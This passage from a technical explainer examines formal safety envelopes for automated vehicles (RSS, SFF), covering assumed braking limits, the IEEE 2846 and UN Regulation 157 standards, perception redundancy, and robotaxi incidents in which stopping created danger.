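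Learned reachable sets lose a different part of the guarantee. A network trained on recorded traffic predicts what drivers usually do, so its sets cover nearly every movement instead of every legal one. If the prediction missed the true movement in one check out of a thousand, then at four checks a second it would be wrong about once every four minutes. Most of those errors would be harmless, but the induction proof holds only if every check is right. Suk and colleagues similarly gave up NVIDIA's proof when they trained a network to predict claimed sets.

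In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions, and conventional reachability analysis sets an explicit boundary by removing every state in which the ego vehicle could collide with another vehicle that moves legally. The system computes fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel. It checks traffic rules against only the most likely movement of each vehicle, so an unexpected but legal movement can still lead it to break a rule but should not lead to a collision.

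Censi and colleagues suggested a similar division within the rulebook. Engineers would write the top-ranked safety rules by hand, and the system would learn details such as how much clearance local drivers leave. Bad training data could then make the car drive rudely or timidly, but could not change the priority of human safety.

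## Assumed limits on how other road users behave

Every guarantee described so far assumes that other road users stay within certain limits. When one car follows another, for example, designers must assume how hard the car ahead might brake. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies an open-source RSS library, gives two candidates, 8 m/s², which German driving schools teach as a rule of thumb, and 12 m/s², which modern cars can reach. IEEE (2022), a slide presentation from the engineering association, adds two regulatory figures. Germany's rules for automated vehicles allow the assumption that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The slides present the second figure as a limit on what is foreseeable, although it describes the automated car's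 own braking.

The table applies these values to the RSS worked example, with both cars at 25 metres per second. The last column gives the number of vehicles one lane could carry if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly that gap.

| Hardest braking assumed ahead (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.2 | 2,110 |
| 8 | 61.6 | 1,360 |
| 10 | 69.4 | 1,220 |
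| 12 | 74.6 | 1,140 |
| Instant stop | 100.7 | 860 |

If everybody left a two-second gap, the same lane would carry about 1,650 vehicles an hour.

### The reasonable worst case

A planner can choose a comfortable path based on the likely case, in which the car ahead holds its speed or brakes gently. A safety guarantee must also cover the unlikely actions by the driver ahead that lead to rear-end crashes.

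The other extreme is to assume the physical worst case. Weast (2020), writing at Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, points out that a car guaranteed never to hit the car in front would always have to assume it was following a race car.

The reasonable worst case lies between the two, but it is hard to say where. IEEE calls behaviour reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition rules out very little, since any behaviour recorded more than once has a measurable rate.

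The IEEE group's own review of pedestrian research found a wide range of speeds. Average speeds at crosswalks were between 1.5 and 1.9 metres per second. One study recorded a jaywalker at 4.6, and others gave a maximum running speed of 12.4, about Usain Bolt's peak. A person standing 5 metres from a car's path would reach it in 3.3 seconds at 1.5 metres per second, 1.1 seconds at 4.6 and 0.4 seconds at 12.4. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 2.2 seconds to stop if it responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

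### What IEEE 2846 requires

IEEE 2846-2022, published in April 2022, is the IEEE standard on these assumptions. For a set of common driving situations, it lists the properties of other road users that a safety model must assume limits for. If the ego vehicle is following another road user, the model must assume a maximum braking rate for the one ahead. If another road user is also following the ego vehicle, the model must include that road user's maximum acceleration, minimum braking and longest response time. For vehicles alongside, the list includes sideways speed and sideways acceleration. The standard also covers oncoming traffic, crosswalks and junctions, with and without a clear view.

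The standard gives the limits as symbols and leaves the values to the user. Two companies could both comply if one assumed that the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² and the other assumed 10 m/s². In the example above, their cars would keep gaps of 38 and 69 metres. The standard also sets no pass or fail criteria, and errors in perception and prediction are outside its scope, according to *WG*, the IEEE working group's home page. The group's slides describe IEEE 2846 as the only standard with a framework for acceptable risk, but this overstates what it provides, because the acceptable risk depends on the values left to the user.

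Two later documents fill in some of the gaps. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice published in April 2025, explains how to decide which assumptions apply to a scene, update them as the scene develops and validate the chosen values. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds situations and road users. According to IEEE (2026), the approved draft was on sale in May 2026 and the formal version was due that summer.

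### Ice, slopes and bends

A limit that suits a dry motorway can be badly wrong on a hill in winter. Koopman and colleagues trace this to the physics of tyres. Grip cannot exceed the friction coefficient μ multiplied by the force that presses the car onto the road. A slope reduces that force slightly, and gravity also pulls the car downhill. The hardest possible braking on a downhill slope of angle θ is therefore

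g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If μ is 0.7, a typical value for dry asphalt, a 10% slope reduces the best possible braking from 6.9 to 5.9 metres per second squared. On ice with μ at 0.1, the same slope reduces it to zero, so the car can't stop at all. Bends also use up grip. At 25 metres per second, a bend with a radius of 300 metres takes 2.1 metres per second squared of it, and a car with 4 available on a slippery road has 3.4 left for braking.

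Koopman and colleagues calculated safe following distances for many combinations of braking ability, with both cars travelling at 25 metres per second and a response time of half a second. If the follower can brake at 0.6 *g* or more and the leader at no more than 1 *g*, the follower needs 40.5 metres. If the follower is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 *g*, it needs 695 metres. The distances range from 1.4 to 727 metres, and a car that always kept the longest one would leave that gap even in warm summer weather.

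One solution is to divide the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive, into small regions called Micro-ODDs. One region might cover dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another might cover steep, icy roads. Each region has fixed bounds on braking, slope and other factors, so engineers can prove the safe distance for the worst case inside it and then try that case on a test track. While driving, the software identifies the current region and applies its distance. If no region matches, the software switches to a defensive region, which usually means stopping.

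Uncertainty then affects only the choice of region. Koopman and colleagues preferred this to putting probability distributions into the RSS formula, because a formula with random inputs can no longer be used to prove anything. The software can use prior knowledge to choose a region. Near freezing point, it can assume that a bridge is icy before any sensor detects ice. When a ball rolls into the street, a warning that plain RSS does not use, it can switch to a region with a very low speed. It can also use data from other vehicles to choose a region without treating the data as fact.

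Dividing conditions into regions helps only if the car can tell the regions apart, which may require it to try its brakes now and then. Timing is a harder problem. Suppose a car on dry road keeps a gap of 40 metres, has to brake hard and meets ice halfway through the stop. The proof for the dry region no longer applies, and switching regions does not give the car more room. Some regions must therefore allow for ice that has not yet been detected, which requires long gaps. Koopman and colleagues accept this, and leave the mathematics of moving between regions to future work. Without it, their method cannot give the rate at which a car would use the wrong region, which largely determines how safe the car is.

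### Fitting the limits to recorded traffic

Researchers can measure what drivers do instead of arguing about what is reasonable. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) took 6,146 car-following episodes from recordings of everyday driving in Shanghai, 223 of them near-crashes. They added the RSS distance to two standard controllers, a simple car-following model and a more complex one that plans ahead, and compared the results with what the human drivers did.

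Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) reduced the severity of at least 80% of the near-crashes, but the original version was judged too conservative. It assumes that the follower accelerates as hard as it can during its response time. A modified version uses the follower's acceleration from the previous time step, or zero if the follower was slowing down, and adds a small gap for when both cars are standing still. The cars drove faster and closer together with the modified rule than with the original. In most of the near-crashes, the controller that plans ahead raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 seconds to 4.08 seconds.

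In the worked example, this shortcut saves a follower at constant speed ten metres, less the standstill gap. Intel's library omits it for two reasons. The software would need information about every unintended acceleration, for example on a downhill slope. And if RSS distances became law, a car would have to keep them whatever its planned motion.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) fitted RSS to 200 Shanghai cut-ins in which the time to collision fell below 3 seconds. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) used data from both safe and critical driving in Los Angeles. Lin and colleagues also mention studies that chose parameters from highD, which contains drone recordings of German motorways.

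Recorded traffic has two weaknesses as a source of limits. Emergencies are rare in it, and highD contains no accidents, so the hardest braking in the data is probably milder than the hardest braking that will eventually happen. People also follow too closely, so engineers who tune RSS to match human gaps build this habit into its safety guarantee.

### Effects on traffic

Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) report that RSS following distances are long enough to make traffic less efficient. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has simulated freeway traffic under RSS with various parameter values and compared it with human driving.

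Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, also from the JRC, explain why the real gap must be longer than the RSS minimum. A car following at exactly the minimum enters a dangerous situation as soon as the car ahead brakes even slightly, and must then brake firmly. They therefore add enough room for the car ahead to brake at its hardest throughout the follower's response time. In the worked example, this raises the gap from 61.6 metres to about 74. A lane of such cars would carry about 1,150 vehicles an hour, roughly 30% fewer than with two-second gaps.

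Long gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in. If somebody moves into the middle of a 74-metre gap, the ego vehicle has to drop back about 40 metres to restore its distance, which makes room for another driver to do the same. On a busy motorway it could keep falling back for the whole journey. According to Intel's documentation, a large difference between the minimum and maximum braking rates makes it impossible to take part in dense traffic.

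Milder assumptions avoid this, but the proof then covers less of what drivers do. Suppose a carmaker assumes that nobody brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared, and its car follows at 38.2 metres. If the leader brakes at 8 and the follower brakes at only the 4 that RSS requires, they collide at 13.7 metres per second (49 km/h). On a dry road the follower could also brake at 8, and would stop with 20 metres to spare. So the mild assumption does little harm as long as the car can brake harder than RSS requires. On a slippery road it cannot, and the leader may still find a patch of better grip.

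The sideways limits in Intel's library are a clearer case of an assumption made for convenience. Two cars 2 metres wide, each in the middle of its own 3-metre lane, have half a metre between their sides and the lane edge. Intel assumes that a human driver may take 2 seconds to respond, and wants the cars to be able to pass each other without triggering RSS. It therefore limits sideways acceleration to 0.2 metres per second squared. A car that drifts at this rate for 2 seconds and then slows its drift at 0.8 moves exactly half a metre. The limit is based on lane width rather than on how drivers behave. Mattas and colleagues used a sideways acceleration of 1.5 in their simulated cut-ins, more than seven times as much.

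### The competent and careful driver

Regulators can describe a good driver and require automated cars to prevent any crash that driver would prevent, instead of setting limits for each road user. UN Regulation No. 157 mainly works this way, requiring a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. Its first version, from 2021, covered motorway driving in one lane at up to 60 km/h, and the UN later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

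The regulation has a simple rule for cut-ins by slower vehicles. If the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time the car needs, expressed as time to collision, to shed that difference by braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds cover its reaction. If the car is 50 km/h faster than the vehicle cutting in, it must avoid a crash when the time to collision is more than about 1.5 seconds, which is a gap of 21 metres.

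An annex adds two simulated drivers. The first notices a cut-in when the other vehicle has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 to move to the brake. Then, if the time to collision is under 2 seconds, it brakes at up to 7.6 metres per second squared. These delays are the same however fast the other vehicle moves sideways. In lanes 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide that moves sideways at half a metre per second is about 10 centimetres into the ego vehicle's lane when the simulated driver can first brake, and the same car moving at 1.8 metres per second is 1.6 metres in.

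The JRC team designed the second driver, the fuzzy safety model, to slow down early, as people do. Fuzzy logic replaces a yes-or-no test with a degree between 0 and 1. The model calculates one distance at which comfortable braking would be enough if the vehicle ahead braked hard, and a shorter one at which only the hardest braking would be enough. Beyond the longer distance, it does nothing. Between the two, it brakes in proportion to the danger, up to the comfortable rate. A separate measure, used when the ego vehicle is closing in on the other, can raise the braking to the maximum. In the cut-in from the previous section, with both cars at 25 metres per second and the JRC's parameters, the model brakes at 2.9 metres per second squared when the cars are 30 metres apart and at 1.8 when they are 50 metres apart.

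Mattas and colleagues simulated many cut-ins with the regulation's cut-in rule, its first driver model, RSS and the fuzzy model. RSS and the fuzzy model prevented crashes in slow cut-ins with large initial gaps that the other two did not, because they started braking before the situation became an emergency. RSS also caused some crashes. When the ego vehicle was much faster than a car drifting slowly into its lane, RSS made the ego vehicle brake, and it was hit by the car it would otherwise have passed.

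Mattas and colleagues' version of RSS assumed that both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, so the safe distance at 25 metres per second is only 29 metres. With the parameters of the worked example, RSS would have started braking in many more cases. The comparison therefore partly reflects the choice of parameters, as they acknowledge. They also tested the models on real motorway data and found the fuzzy model the most suitable, according to the JRC's summary, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. The fuzzy model was included in the proposal to amend the regulation because of these results.

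In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024), Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested whether the two simulated drivers match careful humans when a crash is close. They used 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' driving with cameras and radar. In each, a slower vehicle cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. They reconstructed each scene, removed the human's braking and let each simulated driver take over.

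Without any braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash. The first simulated driver braked in 34 cases. It braked later than the human in 27 of them, and its median delay over all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three cases, all with a fast sideways movement. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked before the human in 28 of the 38 cases, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five cases it braked more than two seconds early, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

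Three crashes are few, and two thirds of the drivers were under 35. The sample also excluded drivers who steered instead of braking and those whose distraction contributed to the near-crash. Olleja and colleagues think the remaining drivers were about average or slightly worse. If so, the first model's result counts more strongly against it, because a competent and careful driver should react sooner than they did. A car could match this model and still hit vehicles that ordinary drivers avoid. The fuzzy model errs the other way. It may count a crash as preventable because it had already slowed for a small wobble that no careful driver would have reacted to.

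### Who sets the numbers

Mattas and colleagues list four ways to regulate automated driving. A regulator can set an overall target, such as a maximum number of deaths, or a target for a fixed set of test scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs. It can specify which crashes a car must avoid, as Regulation No. 157 mostly does. Or it can prescribe how the car drives, for example by making the RSS distance a legal minimum. They consider the last option the most dangerous if the numbers are arbitrary, because it could force every manufacturer to make its cars drive worse. An overall target matches what the public wants, but manufacturers can hardly prove they meet it before their cars are on the road.

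Under Regulation No. 157, regulators set the reference driver's reaction times and braking rates, but the manufacturer is largely free to choose the assumptions inside its own rule envelope. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) proposes that each jurisdiction set the RSS parameters, much as it sets speed limits, so that one country could choose longer gaps and another smoother traffic. Weast similarly reasons that a safe distance may differ between Germany and Italy.

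Companies have had most of the influence over these assumptions. The IEEE working group had eight voting members in May 2026: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, NVIDIA, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. All of them develop automated driving or sell products for it, and milder assumptions would make their vehicles easier to operate in traffic. Regulators attend some meetings as non-voting observers.

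## What the envelope can see

Every proof described so far also assumes that the software correctly detects nearby road users and measures their positions and speeds. If it doesn't, the car can follow every rule and still hit someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold that RSS removes accidents caused by bad planning, so they reserve their whole allowance for accidents that are the car's fault, one per billion hours of driving, for hardware faults, software bugs and sensing mistakes.

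The software's sensing mistakes include missing an object, reporting a "ghost" that does not exist, measuring a real object's position or speed wrongly, and misreading its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light.

### Errors that a wider margin absorbs

SFF accounts for measurement errors by using the least favourable values. For each object, the perception system supplies confidence intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true shape, position, speed and acceleration. Nistér and colleagues compute the constraints at the edge of these ranges, as if the object were as large and as close as the data allow and approaching at the highest plausible speed.

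The same method works for RSS. In the worked example, two cars at 25 metres per second need a gap of 61.6 metres. If the software may overestimate the front car's speed by 1 metre per second and the gap by 5%, the follower needs a measured gap of about 68 metres, 6.5 metres more.

There is less room to spare sideways. Two cars 2 metres wide in the middle of adjacent 3-metre lanes are 1 metre apart, and the lateral parameters used earlier require a gap of 0.6 metres. If the software can measure the neighbour's sideways speed only to within 0.4 metres per second, the required gap rises to 1.08 metres, and even a car centred in the next lane counts as too close.

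Sometimes the true value lies outside the interval. If an interval is right 99.9% of the time and the software updates it ten times a second, it is wrong about once every 100 seconds for each object. Most of these errors are small and brief, but Nistér and colleagues put them in the same category as missed objects, which wider margins cannot fix.

### Errors that no margin repairs

If perception misses a lorry, the envelope has no estimate of its position or speed to adjust. SFF computes no claimed set for the lorry, RSS calculates no distance to it, and the envelope approves a path straight through it.

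Misclassification can be almost as bad. If the software mistakes a standing pedestrian for a signpost, the claimed set stays fixed even though the person could start walking. A person 2 metres from the car's path who steps out at 1.5 metres per second reaches it in 1.3 seconds, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 2.2 seconds to stop. Designers could treat every signpost as a possible pedestrian, but the car would then have to drive very slowly on most city streets.

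Ghosts cause the opposite problem, hard braking for no reason, so designers can't simply tell the car to brake whenever any sensor reports something.

### Comfort and safety in RSS

For comfort, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge a sensing error by its effect on the planner's choice. The planner scores each manoeuvre and picks the one with the highest score. Sensing is accurate enough if the manoeuvre chosen from imperfect sensing data scores almost as well, in the real situation, as the best one available. They allow a small probability of exceptions, which can be lower for gross mistakes than for mild ones.

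Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second and a stationary vehicle is 150 metres ahead. The ego vehicle must start braking at 3 metres per second squared if the stationary vehicle is in its lane, but need not brake if that vehicle is on the shoulder. The two positions may be only 5 metres apart, so a sideways error of about 3% of the distance could confuse them. The same error along the road would hardly matter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure errors in sideways position relative to the lane, in lane widths, and errors in distance along the road as a percentage.

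"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" counts only two kinds of mistake as relevant to safety. In a safety-critical miss, the software treats a dangerous situation as safe, and in a safety-critical ghost it treats a safe situation as dangerous. The paper predicts that ordinary measurement errors will cause few of either, because a planner tuned for comfort keeps the car far from the limits. This is reasonable on an open road but less so in dense traffic, where other drivers keep cutting into the gap ahead.

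Mobileye now defines a perception error more narrowly, as one that "inevitably leads to a crash". This definition excludes missing a cyclist who happens to turn off the road, so the resulting failure rate understates how often the system misperceives its surroundings.

### Two out of three

Both designs use several perception systems to guard against missed objects and false detections. In SFF, the software works out the permitted steering and braking commands separately from the output of each of three or more systems, and allows a command if it is permitted in the majority of cases. With three systems, if one misses a lorry or reports one that isn't there, the other two outvote it.

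In RSS, each of three subsystems decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority decision stands. Let *p* be the probability that a subsystem makes a given kind of mistake in an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that any two subsystems make it together with probability at most *cp*², which is *c* times what it would be if their mistakes were independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two subsystems are wrong, and there are three possible pairs, so the probability that the majority misses a danger is at most 3*cp*². The probability of either a miss or a ghost is at most 6*cp*².

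If *c* is 1, a target of one mistake in a billion hours requires each subsystem to make a given kind of mistake no more than about once in 77,000 hours. Engineers would then need to test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion. They can use recordings, because the way a car drives has little effect on what its sensors detect, and they can replay the same recordings through each new version of the software.

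### Primary, guardian and fallback

A majority vote works for yes-or-no decisions such as braking. But if three systems each draw the lane in a different place, there may be no majority. Lane position matters to a rule envelope because it determines which vehicles count as ahead. Nistér and colleagues also note that perception systems typically have less redundancy for paths than for obstacles.

Mobileye's approach is Primary–Guardian–Fallback fusion, which Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz presented in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. The primary and fallback systems each predict where the lane is, and the guardian only judges whether the primary's lane is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback's lane. A guardian might, for example, check whether the vehicles ahead are driving along the proposed lane.

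For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as a majority vote. Mobileye gives the example of a camera as primary, a radar as guardian and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, as fallback. If the camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows them. If they disagree, the lidar must agree with one of them, and the car follows that majority.

Suppose each system fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The final lane can be wrong in three ways:

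- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is also wrong.
- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it by mistake, and the fallback is wrong.

Each of these requires two failures, so each has a probability of at most ε², and the total is at most 3ε². If each system fails once in 1,000 hours, the combination fails at most about once in 330,000 hours.

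The result depends on the guardian being as reliable as the other two. If it wrongly rejects a good lane once every 10 hours, the third case alone would occur about once in 10,000 hours, because nothing checks the fallback's lane.

### Failures with a common cause

The arithmetic above also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose two perception channels each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻⁸. If 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a shared software bug, the probability is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher. The table shows how quickly this effect grows.

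| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both fail in an hour | Average time between double failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 million hours |
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| 60% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 hours |

Making each channel more reliable does not solve the problem of common-cause failures. Halving each channel's failure rate cuts double failures to a quarter if the channels fail independently, but only to half if common causes dominate. In the RSS calculation, *c* would rise from 1 to nearly 800 if 1% of each subsystem's failures had common causes. To reach one mistake in a billion hours, each subsystem could then make a given kind of mistake only once in 60 million hours, instead of once in 77,000.

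The table counts two failures in the same hour as simultaneous, but how often faults overlap also depends on how long they last. Independent faults that lasted a second each would overlap about six times in a trillion hours. If each went unnoticed for 100 hours, they would overlap about twice in a million hours.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, give reasons to expect lasting faults. Combining data from several sensors can hide the fact that one is degrading, and it does not identify which one. A sensor whose alignment drifts slowly keeps working while its data agree less and less with the other sensors' data.

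### How independent are the channels?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the independence assumption on physical grounds. Bad weather affects cameras but has little effect on radar, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they argue that it makes cameras miss objects and lidar report ghost objects, and the calculation counts these mistakes separately.

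The fog argument is weak because, according to Possenti and colleagues, fog reduces the signal strength and range of both cameras and lidar, so both could miss the same distant car. They also list rain, snow and dirt on the sensor covers as problems for cameras, lidar and radar. Some combinations are worse. If a lidar is slightly out of alignment with the camera and fog sets in, the software may no longer be able to match their data. Possenti and colleagues derived these combinations from known single faults, so their list shows what could go wrong but not how often.

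Neural networks can also make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to the sensors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports how strongly errors were correlated between pairs of networks trained to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. With the same training data and design, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. With separate data, different designs and different starting values, it was still 0.58 and 0.65. Most of the reduction came from separating the data, and changing the design made almost no difference.

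They then simulated different sensors by showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation further, but not enough for the redundancy arithmetic to work. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made each network perform worse.

These were toy problems with error rates of roughly 10% to 30%, far higher than the rates of the rare failures that matter on the road. Gottschalk and colleagues say the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Still, the results mean that engineers have to demonstrate independence rather than assume it.

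On optimistic assumptions, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that showing a perception system to be safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them raises the figure to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The 100,000 hours in the RSS paper are therefore enough only if engineers can establish independence in some other way, such as an argument from physics.

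### Sharing perception with an end-to-end model

Some end-to-end driving models, including UniAD, still produce a list of detected objects, and feeding this list to the rule envelope takes the least extra work. But the list comes from the same cameras and the same early network layers as the planned path. If those layers miss a pale lorry across the road, the model plans a path through it, and the lorry is also missing from the list the envelope checks. The envelope can therefore catch only bad plans around objects the network has detected.

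Suppose a model plans something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and half of these cases involve an object that it did not detect. An envelope that relies on the model's own detections still allows a dangerous plan at least once in 2,000 hours. A separate perception channel that detects 99% of the objects the model misses would let those cases through once in 200,000 hours. If the separate channel missed 60% of them because its training data had the same gaps, it would let them through about once in 3,300 hours.

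Feeding camera, radar and lidar data into a single network does not provide a separate channel either. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that engineers can validate such a network only by testing it as a whole. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz add that it may not learn to use all its sensors. In their mathematical example, two sensors are easy to interpret and a third is hard, and each is wrong with probability ε. The network quickly learns to rely on the easy sensors and guesses when they disagree, which leaves an error rate of ε. The third sensor would settle these cases, but they are so rare that learning to use it takes about 1/ε times as long as training on that sensor alone. Three systems, each trained separately on one sensor and combined by majority vote, quickly reach an error rate of order ε².

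This is a constructed example with five binary inputs from Mobileye, which sells the alternative, and it does not show that real driving networks behave this way. Mobileye's own system also includes an end-to-end component, but the company treats it as a redundant part with low reliability.

### What a separate channel costs

In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye announced that it was developing two completely separate self-driving systems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two systems' probabilities of missing it, which is true only if the failures are independent. If both systems learned from the same automatically labelled recordings, for example, both could miss any type of object that the labelling software overlooked.

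A second system needs its own sensors and a share of the car's computing power. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz estimate that part of a standard network for detecting objects in 32 camera images would need about 100 trillion operations per second. Mobileye's EyeQ6 High chip can perform 34 trillion, so the company had to design a network that needs far less computation.

A perception channel that serves only the envelope can be simpler than the planner's. SFF mainly needs data on what is on the road and how it is moving, while RSS also needs data on lanes and right of way. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design in which several neural networks do the main perception work and a conventional, non-AI path is on standby. A voter excludes any network whose output differs strongly from the others. This removes a single faulty network, but if most of the networks make the same mistake,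 the voter excludes any that are right.

The two channels will also disagree, and the envelope needs a rule for when they do. If any one of three sensors triggers braking, unnecessary braking becomes three times as common, according to a talk by Shashua summarised in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a comparison of safety architectures, finds that a monitor with separate perception is sensitive to false alarms of this kind, and that it catches the main system's mistakes only if its own perception does not share them.

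Another arrangement combines what the two channels perceive before planning, so that the planner uses only space that both mark as free. The monitor then intervenes less often, but the car drives more cautiously all the time. *The Safety Shell* also warns that engineers may end up developing the two perception systems together, which could bring back the shared mistakes that the second system was supposed to prevent.

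## When stopping is not the safe action

The guarantees in RSS and SFF assume that nearby road users behave well and that perception is accurate. They also assume that the car can always stop and that stopping ends the danger.

### Why the proofs end at a standstill

The proof of Theorem 1 can treat each neighbouring vehicle separately because braking satisfies every limit at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a single extra duty could break this, such as a duty to speed up a little when somebody approaches fast from behind. If the car ahead braked at the same moment, the ego vehicle would have to both accelerate and brake. The software would then have to consider all the vehicles together, and the proof would need a different method. RSS therefore leaves this duty out.

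A standstill also completes the induction argument. In the single-lane proof, each dangerous episode ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and a stopped car must not set off while the situation is dangerous. In SFF, a stationary car's claimed set is only the ground it occupies, and Nistér and colleagues state that "sitting still is always allowed". Designers can therefore prove safety for all future time by checking only the few seconds that a stop takes.

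Treating a stop as the safe action is a reasonable starting point, because a stationary car, unlike a two-legged robot that loses power, does not fall over. But the proofs show only that a stopped car will not drive into anyone, and other road users can still hit it.

### Stopping in the path of others

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second with a car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The following driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Under RSS, with the parameters of the worked example, the ego vehicle may brake at anything from 4 to 8 metres per second squared. If it brakes at 4, the follower gets no closer than 6.5 metres. If it brakes at 8, the follower hits it at a closing speed of about 13.7 metres per second (49 km/h). Under both models, the follower is responsible because it was too close. But if the ego vehicle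 braked for an object that wasn't there, the stop led to a crash without preventing another.

Trains cannot stop quickly. Suppose a car stands across a railway line with a train 150 metres away, approaching at 20 m/s and braking at 1 m/s². The train needs 200 metres to stop, so it reaches the car after 10 seconds, still travelling at 10 m/s. The car could clear the tracks by moving 6 metres, which takes about 2.5 seconds at a gentle 2 m/s². SFF nevertheless accepts standing still. RSS requires a car to avoid an accident if it can, but formally only after the other road user has failed to respond properly, and a train driver braking as hard as the train allows has arguably responded properly.

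On 7 January 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix reportedly entered light-rail tracks and stopped as a train approached, according to the AI Incident Database (*Incident 1541*). The passenger got out, and the car then continued along the tracks near another train. Nobody was hurt.

The Independent's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm* describes an incident in Austin, Texas, that March, in which an empty Waymo car stood between the barrier and the tracks, with the barrier resting on its roof, as a train passed. Waymo said the car made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres from the tracks after the warning lights came on. The stop satisfied a collision rule because the car stayed out of the train's path.

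On 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) attributes the stops to a suspected system failure that triggered the cars' safety response. The Republic reported that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the cars from behind, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

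A car stalled like this is also the obstacle in the earlier example of the van that swerves at the last moment. That crash may be nobody's responsibility under RSS.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be the lowest possible, despite the name. The standard also disclaims any role in setting safety requirements.

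A car may have to keep driving to reach a minimal risk condition, for example to leave a motorway lane and park on the shoulder. RSS and SFF require only that the car can reduce its speed to zero, which is always possible. The drive to a better place can fail like any other manoeuvre.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024), a law scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. Koopman combined the two reports into a single timeline and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

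The Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the pedestrian stepped onto the far crosswalk against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and its driver later fled. The table gives the rest of the sequence, timed from when the Cruise car hit her.

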